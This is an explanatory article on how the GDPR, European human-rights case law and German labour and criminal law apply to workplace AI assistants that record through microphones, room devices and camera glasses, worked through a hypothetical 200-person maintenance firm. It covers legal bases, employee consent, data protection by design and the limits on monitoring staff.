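# Privacy by design for AI assistants at work: applying the GDPR to microphones and cameras

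## What workplace assistants record and what the GDPR asks of them

An AI assistant is software that uses AI to interpret speech or images and then answers, acts or takes notes. Employers run assistants in video-meeting software, on meeting-room equipment and laptops and, more recently, in glasses with a built-in camera. In the European Union, nearly everything these assistants take in counts as personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. This includes voices, faces and remarks about colleagues who are not in the room.

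The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data in the EU since May 2018. Article 25, on "data protection by design and by default", requires organisations to build the regulation's principles into the systems they run and to set those systems to do only the processing the task needs. For a microphone or camera, compliance depends on engineering choices: when the device starts recording, how much it captures, where the data is analysed, how long the results are kept, and what happens to data about people who never chose to use the device.

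A hypothetical firm of 200 people in an EU country plans to install an assistant with microphones and a camera in its main meeting room. It also wants to give ten pairs of camera glasses to its maintenance technicians, so they can ask for instructions or show a fault to a colleague while both hands are on a machine. Any employer who buys this equipment faces the same choices, most of them before unpacking the first device.

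### Four kinds of device

A meeting note-taker is software that records a conversation, transcribes it and writes a summary, often with a to-do list. It may join a video call as an extra attendee, or run inside the meeting platform and show a pop-up message. Some people bring a separate recorder, which the others in the meeting may not know about, as ABC News reported in *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use* (2026). The professionals in that article worried most about where the recordings go and how long they stay there. Many note-takers also compute a voiceprint, a numerical model of a voice, for each speaker.

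A room device is fixed in place and has several microphones and usually a wide-angle camera. It has no single user, and anyone who enters the room is in range, including visitors unfamiliar with it. A laptop assistant belongs to one person's account, but its microphone also picks up the neighbouring desk, and some versions read what is on the screen. Smart glasses carry a camera and microphones at eye level wherever the wearer goes. A technician wears them in the firm's own workshop, in a customer's plant room, and perhaps in the street on the way there, where passers-by have had no meeting invitation or door notice to tell them about the device.

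The same assistant software can run on all of these. One company may make the hardware, another the assistant, and a third the calendar or database it gets its answers from, so the brand name on the device does not reliably show who receives the data.

### One request, from microphone to log

Suppose a department head in the firm's meeting room says the hotword, the phrase that switches the device from standby to recording, and continues: "Move Thursday's maintenance review to ten, Jonas is at the hospital until nine." *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021) describes how an assistant handles such a request. The guidelines come from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. Their description is still broadly accurate, though assistants built on large language models merge some of the steps.

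Until someone says the hotword, the device is on standby. Its microphones are on, and a small program compares the incoming sound with the hotword. The program needs a buffer, which holds the last few seconds of sound in memory and continually replaces them with new sound. The buffer already contains personal data, because it holds whatever people nearby were just saying, but according to the EDPB no audio leaves the device at this stage.

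The EDPB described devices on standby as "constantly listening", a phrase the industry disliked. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a think tank funded by a law firm and more than 80 member companies, responded in its *Comments by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership* (2021) by comparing a device on standby to a keyboard waiting for a keypress. CIPL conceded that the comparison is imperfect because hotword detection is probabilistic, so a device can activate when nobody meant to use it. CIPL also mentioned that some providers send microphone audio to their servers as part of detection. This is hard to reconcile with the EDPB's statement that detection happens only on the device, so the firm has reason to ask its vendor whether audio leaves the device during detection.

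When a sound matches the hotword closely enough to pass a set threshold, the device sends the audio to the vendor's servers, which often run a second, stricter check. A recording of the department head's voice then exists outside the building, together with the time, the device's identifier and any logged-in account. The recording includes whatever else the microphones picked up, such as two people finishing a conversation by the door. If the device mistakes another word for the hotword, it sends the same kinds of data even though nobody made a request.

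Speech recognition then turns the sound into text. The transcript keeps the content but loses the tone of voice, from which a program could guess the speaker's age, sex or stress. Jonas is absent and does not know that a vendor's server now holds a statement about his hospital visit. Health information is special-category data, which Article 9 GDPR protects more strictly than ordinary personal data.

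Next the software works out what the speaker wants. The EDPB describes the result as an intention (reschedule a meeting) with "slots", the variables that complete it (the maintenance review, Thursday, ten o'clock). If another company's application carries out the command, that company receives the intention and the slots. Most assistants do not pass on the voice recording, according to the EDPB, but the slots alone can contain health data. An assistant that uses a large language model may pass on more, because the model works from the whole sentence and could well write the reason for the change into the new invitation, which would tell everyone invited where Jonas is on Thursday morning.

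The assistant confirms the change aloud and the device returns to standby, leaving a log. Depending on the product, the log may hold the recording, the transcript, the command, the account and the result. The EDPB sorts such material into primary data (recordings, account details, the history of requests), observed data (device data and activity logs) and inferred data (profiles). Inferred data requires no further recording. For example, somebody could use a year of log entries for one meeting room to work out who meets whom, how often, and which meetings people move at short notice.

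A note-taking assistant follows the same steps but doesn't pause between requests, so it records an hour of conversation instead of one sentence. The glasses also capture images, so a technician who asks "which valve is this?" sends a picture of the valve and anyone standing behind it.

### The principles, and who answers for them

Every item in that chain, from the buffer to the log entry, falls under the principles in Article 5 GDPR:

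- Lawfulness, fairness and transparency: have a legal basis (one of the six grounds in Article 6) for each use, do not deceive or unjustifiably harm people, and tell them what happens to their data.
- Purpose limitation: collect data for specified, explicit purposes and do not reuse them in ways incompatible with those purposes.
- Data minimisation: process only what is adequate, relevant and necessary for the purpose.
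- Accuracy: keep data correct and, where necessary, up to date.
- Storage limitation: keep data in identifiable form no longer than the purpose needs.
- Integrity and confidentiality: protect data against unauthorised use, loss and damage.
- Accountability: take responsibility for all of the above and be able to prove it.

The last principle falls on the controller, whoever decides why and how to process the data. A processor, such as a transcription vendor, handles data on the controller's behalf. In the meeting room the controller is normally the employer, because it chose to use an assistant and decided which meetings the assistant covers, whose voices it may capture and who may read the notes. It matters little that engineers elsewhere wrote the software, since the employer could have bought a different product, set this one differently or gone on taking notes by hand. The employer also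 cannot use the GDPR's exemption for purely personal or household activity.

The EDPB gives the example of a bank that lets customers manage their accounts by voice. The bank is the controller because it determines the purposes and essential means of the processing, and the company that provides the voice assistant is its processor. If that company also uses the customers' requests to improve its own speech recognition, it becomes a controller for that use. The firm's vendor could easily hold both roles at once, as a processor when it transcribes Monday's meeting and as a controller when it trains a model on the transcript. The firm therefore has to determine the roles separately for each use of the data.

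CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include developers of assistants, objected in its *Draft Guidelines on Virtual Voice Assistants* (2021) that the EDPB had too readily treated the vendor as a processor. It argued that a vendor may decide for itself which data to collect and what to pass to the bank. Both companies would then be controllers in their own right, like a travel agency and the airline to which it sends a customer's details. The EDPB's text leaves room for this reading because it calls for a case-by-case analysis. But the firm would then be handing employees' speech to an independent company with its own purposes, and would need a legal basis to do so.

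### When the assistant uses the device's own storage

Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, the source of cookie banners, applies alongside the GDPR. It covers anyone who stores information on a user's "terminal equipment", meaning a device that connects to a public network, such as a phone, laptop or smart speaker. It also covers anyone who gains access to information already on the device, and it applies whether or not the information is personal data. The user must consent beforehand unless the storage or access is for transmitting a communication or is strictly necessary for a service the user explicitly requested. The EDPB applies the rule to voice assistants because the provider obtains voice data from the device. Carrying out the department head's request falls under the exception for requested services, but reading the same audio from the device to build a profile does not. An accidental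 activation very probably fits neither exception, since nobody requested anything. Any later use of the data still needs its own legal basis under the GDPR.

Most of the industry's criticism in 2021 focused on this point. CIPL and CCIA Europe both argued that an assistant is software, not equipment, and that the provider does not access the device; the user sends the sound to the provider, much as someone sends an email. The retail association EuroCommerce (2021) also insisted that the directive should not apply by default. The EDPB changed its wording but not its conclusion. According to CCIA Europe, the draft had said that assistants "should be considered as 'terminal equipment'", whereas the final version treats the assistant as a software service that always operates through a physical device. The EDPB conceded in a footnote that the question would need to be reconsidered once devices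 could provide some of the service locally.

The EDPB wants consent tied to specific users, which in a room with twelve people would mean finding out who is speaking. CIPL warned that providers might end up identifying people by voice for every command, even though the rule is meant to protect privacy. But the EDPB also advises controllers to process unregistered users' data only to execute their requests. A firm that uses its room device only for that purpose does not need to match consents to voices.

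These rules may change. In 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments under which Article 5(3) would no longer apply in certain cases, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They will next negotiate with the European Parliament, as White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Until the two sides agree and a new text takes effect, the firm has to plan with the current one.

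### What Article 25 requires

Article 25(1), on data protection by design, requires the controller to put in place "appropriate technical and organisational measures" that carry out the Article 5 principles effectively and protect people's rights. The duty starts when the controller decides on the means of processing and lasts until the processing ends. The EDPB's *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020) treat the purchase of hardware, software and services as part of that decision, so the duty already applies while a firm is comparing room devices to buy.

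No particular measure is compulsory, but the measures the controller chooses must work, and it must be able to show that they do. The EDPB suggests using performance indicators, such as the percentage of false positives, which suits a listening device well. The firm could count how often the room assistant activates when nobody called it, and change the settings or the device if this happens too often.

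In choosing measures the controller weighs four things:

- The state of the art. This means the most effective technology available on the market, so neither a laboratory prototype nor simply what everyone has always used. It moves. If good room devices that transcribe speech locally come on sale, a firm that sends all its audio to a server has to reconsider, and a measure that was adequate at purchase can stop being adequate.
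- The cost of implementation, which includes staff time. A controller may pick the cheaper of two effective measures. It may not plead cost as a reason to breach the principles.
- The nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing. Among the characteristics that belong under "nature" the EDPB lists "skewed power relations", a fair description of employment.
- The risks to people's rights, by likelihood and severity. The controller has to assess these for its own case, even if it starts from a standard or a checklist.

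Under paragraph 2, which is stricter and simpler, the controller may by default process only the data necessary for each specific purpose. This limit applies to the amount of data collected, the extent of the processing, the storage period and the number of people with access. Unlike paragraph 1, paragraph 2 does not mention cost or the state of the art, although the EDPB uses the same factors when it discusses the design of default settings.

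According to the EDPB, a controller who buys an off-the-shelf product should assess its risks and switch off every function that lacks a legal basis or does not fit the purpose. Suppose a firm wants a room assistant to take minutes of project meetings, and the product arrives with speaker recognition, mood analysis and company-wide access to transcripts turned on. The firm has to turn these off before the first meeting, and it is responsible for any factory settings it leaves unchanged.

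The EDPB states that Article 25 sets no lower threshold for small and medium-sized enterprises, such as a firm of 200 people. The EDPB does advise them to start with a small processing operation and extend it later. The requirements also apply to older systems. If existing equipment does not meet them and nobody can change it, the controller may not use it for personal data.

Ann Cavoukian, of Ontario's privacy commission, developed "privacy by design" in the 1990s, before the GDPR existed, and later set it out in seven principles. Among them are that privacy should be the default setting and that a good design can have both privacy and full functionality. The principles were advice for anyone who builds or runs a system. Article 25 of the GDPR is narrower, because its measures have to implement the GDPR's own principles and rights. It is also enforceable. An authority can order changes,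 ban the processing, or fine the controller up to €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The GDPR does not promise full functionality, so if a feature of the glasses needs more data than the purpose justifies, the technicians have to do without it.

### The manufacturer's choices and the firm's liability

Article 25 binds controllers, but a controller rarely designs the product. In the EDPB's list of roles for voice assistants, the provider decides how the device wakes, where processing happens, who can access data, how records are managed, what the hardware can do and what the default functions are. A business that puts the finished assistant in its meeting rooms appears in the same list as the "owner" of a physical space, yet it has to answer for the design.

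Recital 78 of the GDPR, part of the explanatory preamble, says that producers "should be encouraged" to take data protection into account. A recital creates no duty, so an authority cannot fine a manufacturer for ignoring it. When the EDPB consulted on its Article 25 guidelines, McAuley, Koene and Chen (2020), in *Comments on EDPB Guidelines 4/2019*, urged it to make a stronger case for technology providers to meet the same requirements as controllers. The final version calls producers and processors "key enablers" and makes many recommendations to them, but guidance cannot impose duties on anyone the law does not cover.

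Germany's data protection authorities want the law to change. *DSGVO-Reform* (2025), by their joint conference, the Datenschutzkonferenz (DSK), argues that the principles of Article 25 are in substance meant for manufacturers, importers and suppliers, but that the legal duty falls only on those who use the products. Users are then solely liable for designs they cannot influence. The DSK proposes making manufacturers responsible and having them issue declarations of conformity, which small firms could rely on when they have to account for their choices. It expects little extra work for manufacturers, because the EU's Cyber Resilience Act already requires most of it. It also wants the duty on defaults to cover processors. The German government made a matching proposal the same month, according to *German Government Proposes GDPR Reform to Shift Responsibility to Manufacturers* on the law-firm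 blog Inside Privacy. The DSK criticised the Commission for leaving the idea out of its Digital Omnibus, because it saw this as a simple change that would have eased the burden on smaller companies.

There is a case for leaving the main duty with controllers, because what counts as necessary depends on the purpose. The maker of a pair of camera glasses does not know whether the buyer will use them to repair pumps or to watch the people who repair pumps, and the same glasses can be lawful in the first use and unlawful in the second. This is a reason for controllers to keep a duty, but not a reason to exempt manufacturers from the parts that do not depend on purpose, such as including a recording light or a way to switch off the vendor's own reuse of the audio. The DSK has the better argument on those parts.

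For now, the firm can make up the difference in two ways, the first of which is through purchasing. The EDPB advises controllers to avoid suppliers whose systems do not let them comply, to demand evidence of how a product supports compliance, and to require suppliers by contract to report changes in the state of the art. The firm could also require that new functions arrive switched off, since a software update can otherwise undo the settings it chose. Article 28 GDPR already requires a contract with any processor, and the processor may act only on the controller's instructions.

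The effect of such terms depends on the customer's bargaining power. In 2021 the EDPB counted fewer than a dozen providers in the voice assistant market, and a customer with one meeting room is unlikely to get any of them to change its standard contract. The customer can decline to buy, but that puts pressure on a vendor only if enough other customers do the same.

The second means is the impact assessment, the written risk analysis that Article 35 GDPR requires before any processing likely to result in a high risk to people. In it, the firm describes the planned processing, assesses whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and the measures to address them. If a high risk remains despite those measures, the firm has to consult its data protection authority before processing starts.

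The EDPB thinks it "very likely" that voice assistants need a data protection impact assessment, because they may observe or monitor people, use new technology, and involve sensitive data and vulnerable people. It also cites Article 35(3)(c), on large-scale systematic monitoring, but this fits the firm less well because the provision concerns publicly accessible areas, and a meeting room is not one. Under the authorities' general guidelines on impact assessments, however, meeting two of nine criteria is usually enough. Employees count as vulnerable because they can seldom refuse their employer, so a device that can record staff and relies on new technology meets three criteria, even without sensitive data such as the remark about Jonas and the hospital.

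An impact assessment makes the firm find out what the vendor's code does, and the vendor, as a processor, has to help. The firm should do the assessment before signing, so that it can still reject a vendor that cannot say where the audio goes or how to delete it. It should assess the glasses separately because they capture different people in different places.

### What the voice-assistant guidelines are worth

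The EDPB adopted Guidelines 02/2021 in July 2021, after a public consultation on a draft from that March. They do not bind firms or courts, but they matter in practice because the authorities that wrote them would also investigate a complaint. An employer may depart from them but should be ready to explain why.

They are also written for a consumer product, a smart speaker or phone whose owner has an account with the provider. Part of the legal reasoning relies on the contract between that owner and the provider, but an employee who speaks to the device in the meeting room has no such contract. The technical description and the advice on defaults apply better in the workplace than the advice on legal bases.

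The EDPB asks providers to consider, for each function, whether the assistant needs to know who is speaking. Managing someone's diary requires a registered user, but an internet search may not. If a service can work without the user's identity, the assistant should not attach it to the command. According to the EDPB, a privacy-friendly assistant would by default process data only to execute requests, and "would store neither voice data nor a register of executed commands".

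CIPL objected that the EDPB's default ignores maintenance and improvement. It argued that if nobody can examine failed requests, the assistant will keep failing and people will stop using it. CIPL asked the EDPB to recognise improvement as a legitimate interest and to recommend ways to do it with minimal data, such as using random identifiers instead of accounts. The EDPB kept its wording. The objection has some force for accents, since a system that never learns from its errors will keep misunderstanding the same people. But a default is only a product's initial setting, so a vendor can still ask for recordings for a stated purpose, and the firm can agree or refuse. The EDPB's default prevents vendors from collecting recordings just because nobody turned collection off.

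In the meeting room, the default of storing nothing works for commands. Once the assistant has dimmed the lights or moved the maintenance review, the firm no longer needs the recording or the list of commands. Minutes are different because the firm wants the record. The default then has to follow the purpose, so the firm keeps the written notes and needs a separate reason to keep anything else, including the audio.

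## On what legal ground an employer may record staff

Even with good default settings, a firm needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 GDPR to record people lawfully: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task or legitimate interests. A private company that wants minutes of its meetings can rule out vital interests and public tasks. Consent is usually invalid between an employer and its staff, although people usually ask before they record someone and many note-taking tools come with a consent pop-up.

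### Why employee consent is rarely free

Article 4(11) GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" sign of agreement. Under Article 7(3), a person can withdraw consent at any time, as easily as they gave it. An employer can meet most of these conditions by naming one purpose, explaining who will read the transcript and providing a button for withdrawal. It is harder to show that consent is "freely given", which the EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) interpret to mean that people have a real choice and can refuse or withdraw without detriment.

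An employee depends on the employer. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, defined an employee in *Hauptpersonalrat der Lehrerinnen und Lehrer beim Hessischen Kultusministerium* (2023) as someone who works in a relationship of subordination to an employer and therefore under its control. The employer decides on pay, shifts, promotion and dismissal, so an employee who refuses a request may suffer for it even if nobody makes a threat. A technician who declines to wear recording glasses cannot know whether her supervisor will remember it when a better post comes up.

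The EDPB considers both the fear of such consequences and the real risk of them. It concludes that consent cannot be the legal basis for most data processing at work. Its predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party (WP29), likewise found that employees are "seldom in a position to freely give, refuse or revoke consent".

This argument is about likelihood, so it allows exceptions. The EDPB accepts consent where refusing has no adverse consequences at all. In its example, a film crew will be working in part of an office, and before asking for consent, the employer arranges equivalent desks elsewhere for anyone who does not want to appear in the background.

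The rule on consent stops an employer from using a signature to justify recording staff, but it does not forbid the recording itself. The employer has to show that the recording is necessary, and a court can check whether it is. This limited effect answers the objection that the law treats employment contracts as valid even though people accept their jobs under the same imbalance of power.

More seriously, an employer relying on legitimate interests may record someone who would have refused. Under Article 21 GDPR that person may object, but the employer can override the objection if it has compelling grounds. Aida Ponce Del Castillo, a researcher at the European Trade Union Institute, argues in Social Europe's *AI Note-Takers at Work* (2026) that the imbalance of power invalidates employees' consent, but she also recommends recording only with the explicit consent of every participant. The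 two positions are compatible if agreement is an extra safeguard and not the legal basis. The employer could rely on legitimate interests and still let anyone in the room have the assistant switched off without giving a reason. Its privacy notice should describe this as a house rule and name legitimate interests as the legal basis.

### Dictation, pop-ups and captions

A firm might offer staff a dictation tool for writing reports that records only the people who choose to use it. Staff can type their reports instead, so consent can be valid if the choice remains free in practice. It would not be free if the firm set deadlines that only people who dictate could meet.

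The data protection act of the German state of Hesse, which the CJEU quoted in its 2023 judgment, lists two signs that an employee's consent is free: a legal or economic advantage for the employee, or an interest shared with the employer. The dictation tool fits the second sign well. An economic advantage is a less reliable sign, because if the firm paid a bonus to technicians who let their glasses record, those who refused would lose money, and the consent would fail the EDPB's test.

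A meeting pop-up that tells people to stay if they agree and leave if they do not is a much weaker case. An employee whose manager has called the meeting cannot leave without missing work, so staying is little evidence of agreement. According to the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen, someone in a brainstorming session can agree unwillingly, object and look uncooperative, or stay silent and contribute nothing. With some products, the other participants may not get a pop-up at all. The transcription service Otter.ai leaves it to the account holder to obtain everyone else's permission, according to Social Europe. However, one colleague cannot consent for another.

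According to the same blog, consent is possible at an information meeting where management announces new policies, because the speaker has agreed to the transcription and anyone who wants to keep their voice out of it can ask questions in the chat. This works for people who don't need to speak, although a chat message also leaves a written record, usually with a name on it. It works less well for a junior employee whose manager has told them to present. In other meetings, the pop-up is still useful as a notice that recording is about to start.

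An engineer who is hard of hearing may need live captions to follow a project meeting, and cannot refuse them without losing access to the discussion. The software mostly processes the colleagues' speech, so if the firm relied on their consent, any one of them could block the captions.

A legal obligation is a more plausible basis. Article 5 of the EU's Employment Equality Directive requires employers to take appropriate measures so that a disabled person can do their job, unless the burden is disproportionate. Where national law imposes this duty on the firm and captions are the appropriate measure, the firm can argue that it has to process the speech. If the national law is too general to support that argument, the firm can still rely on its legitimate interest in letting every employee take part. Under either basis, the captions only have to appear on a screen for a few seconds. Saving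 them as a transcript would be a separate use that needs its own justification. The invitation should not say who needs the captions, because that could reveal health data.

### The legitimate-interests test for two meetings

The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2024), a version for public consultation, describe legitimate interests as neither a "last resort" nor an automatic choice. The controller has to work through three steps, which the legal news site Mondaq's *Understanding legitimate interests under the GDPR* summarises:

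1. Identify a legitimate interest of the controller or a third party.
2. Show that the processing is necessary for that interest.
3. Check that the interests and rights of the people affected do not outweigh it.

If the processing fails at any step, the firm cannot use this legal basis.

The first example is a project meeting in which eight engineers discuss replacing a pump. The firm has a lawful and easily stated interest in a reliable record of decisions and tasks.

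Whether recording is necessary is less clear, because firms took minutes long before they had software for it. However, a person who takes minutes can hardly take a full part in the discussion and may miss things, which is a fair reason to let the assistant draft them. This does not justify keeping every sentence, since minutes consist of decisions, tasks and perhaps the main reasons. The firm could also try switching the assistant on only for the last ten minutes of the meeting, while the chair reads the decisions aloud. If the resulting record is just as useful, recording the whole meeting is not necessary.

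The engineers expect their colleagues to hear them, but they do not expect their half-formed ideas to be kept in a searchable archive. The intrusion is modest, and the firm has a good case, if the notes leave out who argued what, nobody uses them to judge performance, and the firm deletes the audio once the chair has approved the text. Keeping a verbatim transcript with names, open to every manager, would probably fail the balancing test.

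The limits do not solve the problem of remarks like the one about Jonas's hospital visit. Health data is special-category data, so it needs an exception under Article 9 as well as a legal basis under Article 6. Legitimate interests is not one of those exceptions, and none of them obviously fits a passing comment about an absent colleague's health. The firm can reduce the problem, but not remove it, by telling people to keep such matters out of recorded meetings, giving the chair a pause button and setting the software to leave health details out of the notes.

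If the firm calls a technician to a disciplinary hearing for bypassing a safety lock, it has a stronger interest in an exact record than it had in the project meeting, because the two sides may later disagree about what someone said. *On the record* (2026), by the law firm Linklaters, acknowledges that a verbatim record arguably removes such disputes.

The case for necessity is weaker, however, because only four people talk for perhaps an hour, and a note-taker can write down what they say for both sides to correct and sign. The employer's case is even weaker on the balance of interests. The technician has to attend and could lose their job, illness or union membership may well come up, and a vendor's server would hold the whole conversation.

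Leaving the tool on too long is another risk. The law firm Linklaters describes two managers who stay on a call after a formal meeting to talk about a colleague's performance. The assistant is still transcribing, and it sends the text to everyone who attended the meeting, including that colleague. Linklaters suggests that employers might exclude formal HR meetings from transcription. That is the right default for this employer, and the simplest way to apply it is to hold hearings in a room without the device.

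A recording could also protect the technician against slanted minutes. This is a good reason to let the technician ask for one, but it does not justify recording every hearing. If the technician asks after the firm has offered written minutes, and with a representative present, the consent is much more likely to be freely given. The firm should then give the technician a copy of the recording.

In either meeting, the firm has to tell people beforehand which interest it relies on. The German Federal Administrative Court has confirmed that a controller who doesn't do this cannot rely on legitimate interests as a legal basis, according to Baker McKenzie's *HR Privacy and Workplace AI Newsletter*. An invitation that mentions only "legitimate interests" is therefore too vague. It has to state the specific interest, such as "to draft minutes of the project's decisions". If customers attend, the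 firm has to weigh their interests separately.

### When a contract or a legal obligation can serve

The contract basis in Article 6(1)(b) covers processing that is necessary to perform a contract with the person concerned. An employer needs bank details to pay wages, but an engineer can work without a recording of every meeting. Adding a recording clause to the employment contract does not change this, because the test is whether the work requires the data. The basis does cover filming an employee whose job is to present training videos, though it would not cover filming a colleague who walks through the shot.

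A legal obligation under Article 6(1)(c) has to come from EU or national law, and that law has to determine the purpose of the processing, as the CJEU's *Live streaming by videoconference of classes in state school education* (2023) explains. EU financial rules, for example, oblige investment firms to record certain telephone calls about client orders. The maintenance firm has no comparable duty to record its meetings. It may have to document a safety inspection, but a signed checklist is usually enough, so that duty does not justify filming the inspection through a technician's glasses.

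### What the Strasbourg court requires of monitoring

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg applies the European Convention on Human Rights, not EU law. Article 8 of the Convention protects private life and correspondence. The court rules on the conduct of states, so in a dispute with a private employer it examines whether the national courts properly protected the employee. Its criteria are still useful to a firm because they show what a judge would consider when weighing the employer's interests against the employee's.

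Bogdan Bărbulescu worked for a private company in Romania and had set up a Yahoo Messenger account to help its clients. The American Society of International Law recounts that the company monitored the account, found private conversations with his brother and his fiancée, and dismissed him in 2007. Staff knew that the company banned private use of its equipment, but employees cannot tell from such a ban that their employer may read their messages.

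The European Court of Human Rights' *Grand Chamber judgment in the case of Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017) found a violation of Article 8 by eleven votes to six. The Romanian courts had not established whether Bărbulescu received prior notice, why the company needed the monitoring or whether it could have used a less intrusive method. They had also failed to consider that nobody had told him how far the monitoring went. The judgment does not ban monitoring, but it requires a stronger reason for reading the content of communications than for recording that they took place. An employer would need that stronger reason to use a meeting assistant, because the assistant takes in only content.

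The second case had the opposite result. A supermarket near Barcelona recorded losses of about €82,000 between February and June 2009. The manager installed visible cameras at the entrances and exits and told the staff about them. He also hid cameras above the tills and told nobody. Within ten days the footage showed employees stealing goods or letting others take them. The company dismissed fourteen people, and five of them complained to the European Court of Human Rights.

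In the European Court of Human Rights' *López Ribalda and Others v. Spain* (2019), the Grand Chamber found no violation. It adapted the Bărbulescu criteria to video and told national courts to consider six factors:

- whether the employer gave clear notice in advance
- how far the monitoring went, in space, time and number of viewers
- whether the employer had legitimate reasons
- whether a less intrusive method would have achieved the aim
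- what consequences the monitoring had for the employee, and whether the employer used the results only for the stated aim
- what safeguards the employee had

The supermarket had not told staff about the hidden cameras, but the other factors favoured it. It had a reasonable suspicion of serious misconduct, filmed only the checkout area, stopped after ten days and showed the recordings to three people before informing the staff concerned. The court also accepted that a warning might have defeated the purpose of the filming.

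The firm suspects nobody and has no reason to hide its assistant, so it lacks the justification that excused the supermarket's silence. The judgment also does not release an employer from the GDPR's duty to inform, because the court was interpreting the Convention and the events took place nine years before the GDPR applied.

The court also looks at where the recording takes place. It considers an employee's expectation of privacy very high in toilets and cloakrooms, high in closed working areas such as offices, and lower in places that colleagues or the public can see. The meeting room with its door shut resembles an office. The workshop is more open, but a technician could wear the glasses into a changing room, so the firm has to ban the glasses in such places or have them switch off automatically.

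The firm also cannot argue that a work meeting has nothing to do with private life. When a Montenegrin university put cameras in its lecture halls, two professors brought a claim, which the national courts rejected because they regarded the halls as public areas. The European Court of Human Rights disagreed and found a violation because private life can include professional activities, according to its factsheet *Surveillance at workplace* (2022).

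### National employment rules and works agreements

Article 88 GDPR allows member states to adopt "more specific rules" on employees' data, by law or through collective agreements. Under Article 88(2), these rules must include suitable measures to protect dignity, legitimate interests and fundamental rights, with particular attention to transparency, data transfers within a corporate group and monitoring systems. The rules on recording staff therefore differ between EU countries, within limits set by the CJEU.

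The CJEU's 2023 judgment concerned live video lessons in Hesse during the pandemic. Hesse asked pupils or their parents for consent, but not the teachers. A staff committee representing the teachers sued. The education minister replied that Hesse's data protection act already permitted employers to process data necessary for the employment relationship. The CJEU held that a national rule which merely repeats the GDPR's general conditions is not a "more specific rule". A national court must disregard such a rule unless it qualifies as a legal basis in another way, for instance by laying down a public task.

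Section 26(1) of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act contains a very similar clause. *Germany*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, concluded that such general clauses are inapplicable. The practical effect for a private firm is limited, because it must rely on Article 6 GDPR instead and again prove necessity.

Many German employers relied instead on works agreements, which are contracts between an employer and the works council that employees elect to represent them. German labour courts had largely allowed the two sides some leeway in what they agreed, according to CMS's *European Court of Justice*. The CJEU ended that leeway in a case about personnel software.

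The employee who sued chaired his company's works council. In 2017 the company began moving staff data to Workday, a cloud service, and sent the data to its parent company's server in the United States. A works agreement permitted it to transfer ten kinds of data for the test phase, such as names, start dates and work telephone numbers. The chairman claimed that the company had also sent his salary details, tax number, nationality and marital status, and that invented data would have been enough for a test.

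In *MK v K GmbH* (2024), the CJEU held that a works agreement must comply with Articles 5, 6 and 9 GDPR as well as Article 88. It accepted that employers and works councils often know best what a workplace needs, but held that they may not trade away data protection for economic or practical convenience, and that a court may fully review whether the processing is necessary. The German Federal Labour Court later awarded the employee €200 in damages, according to a CJEU bulletin. The sum is small, but in a firm of 200 the same mistake could affect every employee.

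A works agreement is still useful because it can list the kinds of meeting in which the assistant may run, ban the use of transcripts in appraisals and specify who may read them. But it cannot make an unnecessary recording lawful.

### Whether staff have a say before the device arrives

In Germany, the works council also has a say in whether the employer may introduce the device. Section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act gives it a right of co-determination over technical devices "designed" to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court reads this as covering any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. An assistant that records who said what can do this, as can glasses that film a repair.

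The employer therefore needs the works council's agreement before it introduces either. If they cannot agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides, so the works council can delay the assistant and shape its terms but has no absolute veto. The right exists only where employees have elected a works council, and not every firm of 200 people has one.

The United Kingdom, which has its own version of the GDPR, has been considering whether to strengthen workers' say. The UK government's *Make Work Pay* (2026), a consultation on workplace monitoring technologies, ran from 8 July to 30 September 2026. It covered digital tools that employers use to collect or analyse information about workers, including their communications. The government proposed eight principles, among them a clear purpose, worker engagement and the use of less intrusive measures where these would do. It asked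 for views on three options:

- A statutory code of practice. It would create no new right to sue, but a tribunal could adjust compensation by up to 25 per cent if an employer had unreasonably ignored it.
- A legal duty to consult and negotiate with trade unions or elected representatives before introducing monitoring.
- Guidance without statutory force.

The government stated no settled preference and said that it might not intervene. Even the duty to negotiate would be weaker than German co-determination, because the employer could go ahead without an agreement. The government said that such a duty could be hard to apply to software that changes through pilots and updates. Meeting assistants raise this problem, since a vendor can add speaker recognition or mood analysis to a product that staff discussed a year earlier. An agreement could address this by requiring the employer to consult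 staff again before turning on any function that monitors people in a new way.

### When recording is a crime

Under Section 201 of the German Criminal Code, a person who records someone else's non-public speech without authorisation faces a fine or up to three years in prison. The offence also covers anyone who uses such a recording or gives a third party access to it. A conversation in a closed meeting room is non-public. The rule applies to staff as well as employers, so a technician who secretly records a disciplinary hearing on a phone also risks prosecution. The offence requires intent, so nobody normally commits it when an assistant activates by mistake.

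A German employer has to satisfy both the GDPR and criminal law, and agreement matters more under criminal law. People who hear a clear announcement and go on talking may authorise the recording under criminal law, even though an employee's decision to stay would rarely count as free consent under Article 6 of the GDPR. The firm's legitimate interest in good minutes does not automatically authorise it under criminal law to record someone who has objected.

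It is less clear whether live transcription counts as recording if the software discards the sound at once, because the provision refers to recording on a sound carrier. A cautious firm would treat it as covered. The rules differ in other countries, some of which allow people to record conversations they take part in. For technicians who cross borders with their glasses, the simplest rule is to keep sound recording off unless everyone within range knows about it and has agreed.

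## Purpose limitation: what a recording may be used for

A legal basis covers a particular use of a recording. If the firm may record a project meeting to draft minutes, it cannot assume that it may also consult the recording to decide on bonuses. Under the principle of purpose limitation in Article 5(1)(b) GDPR, the controller must specify a legitimate purpose before anyone switches on the microphone, and must never use the data in a way that is incompatible with that purpose.

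### Writing the purpose down

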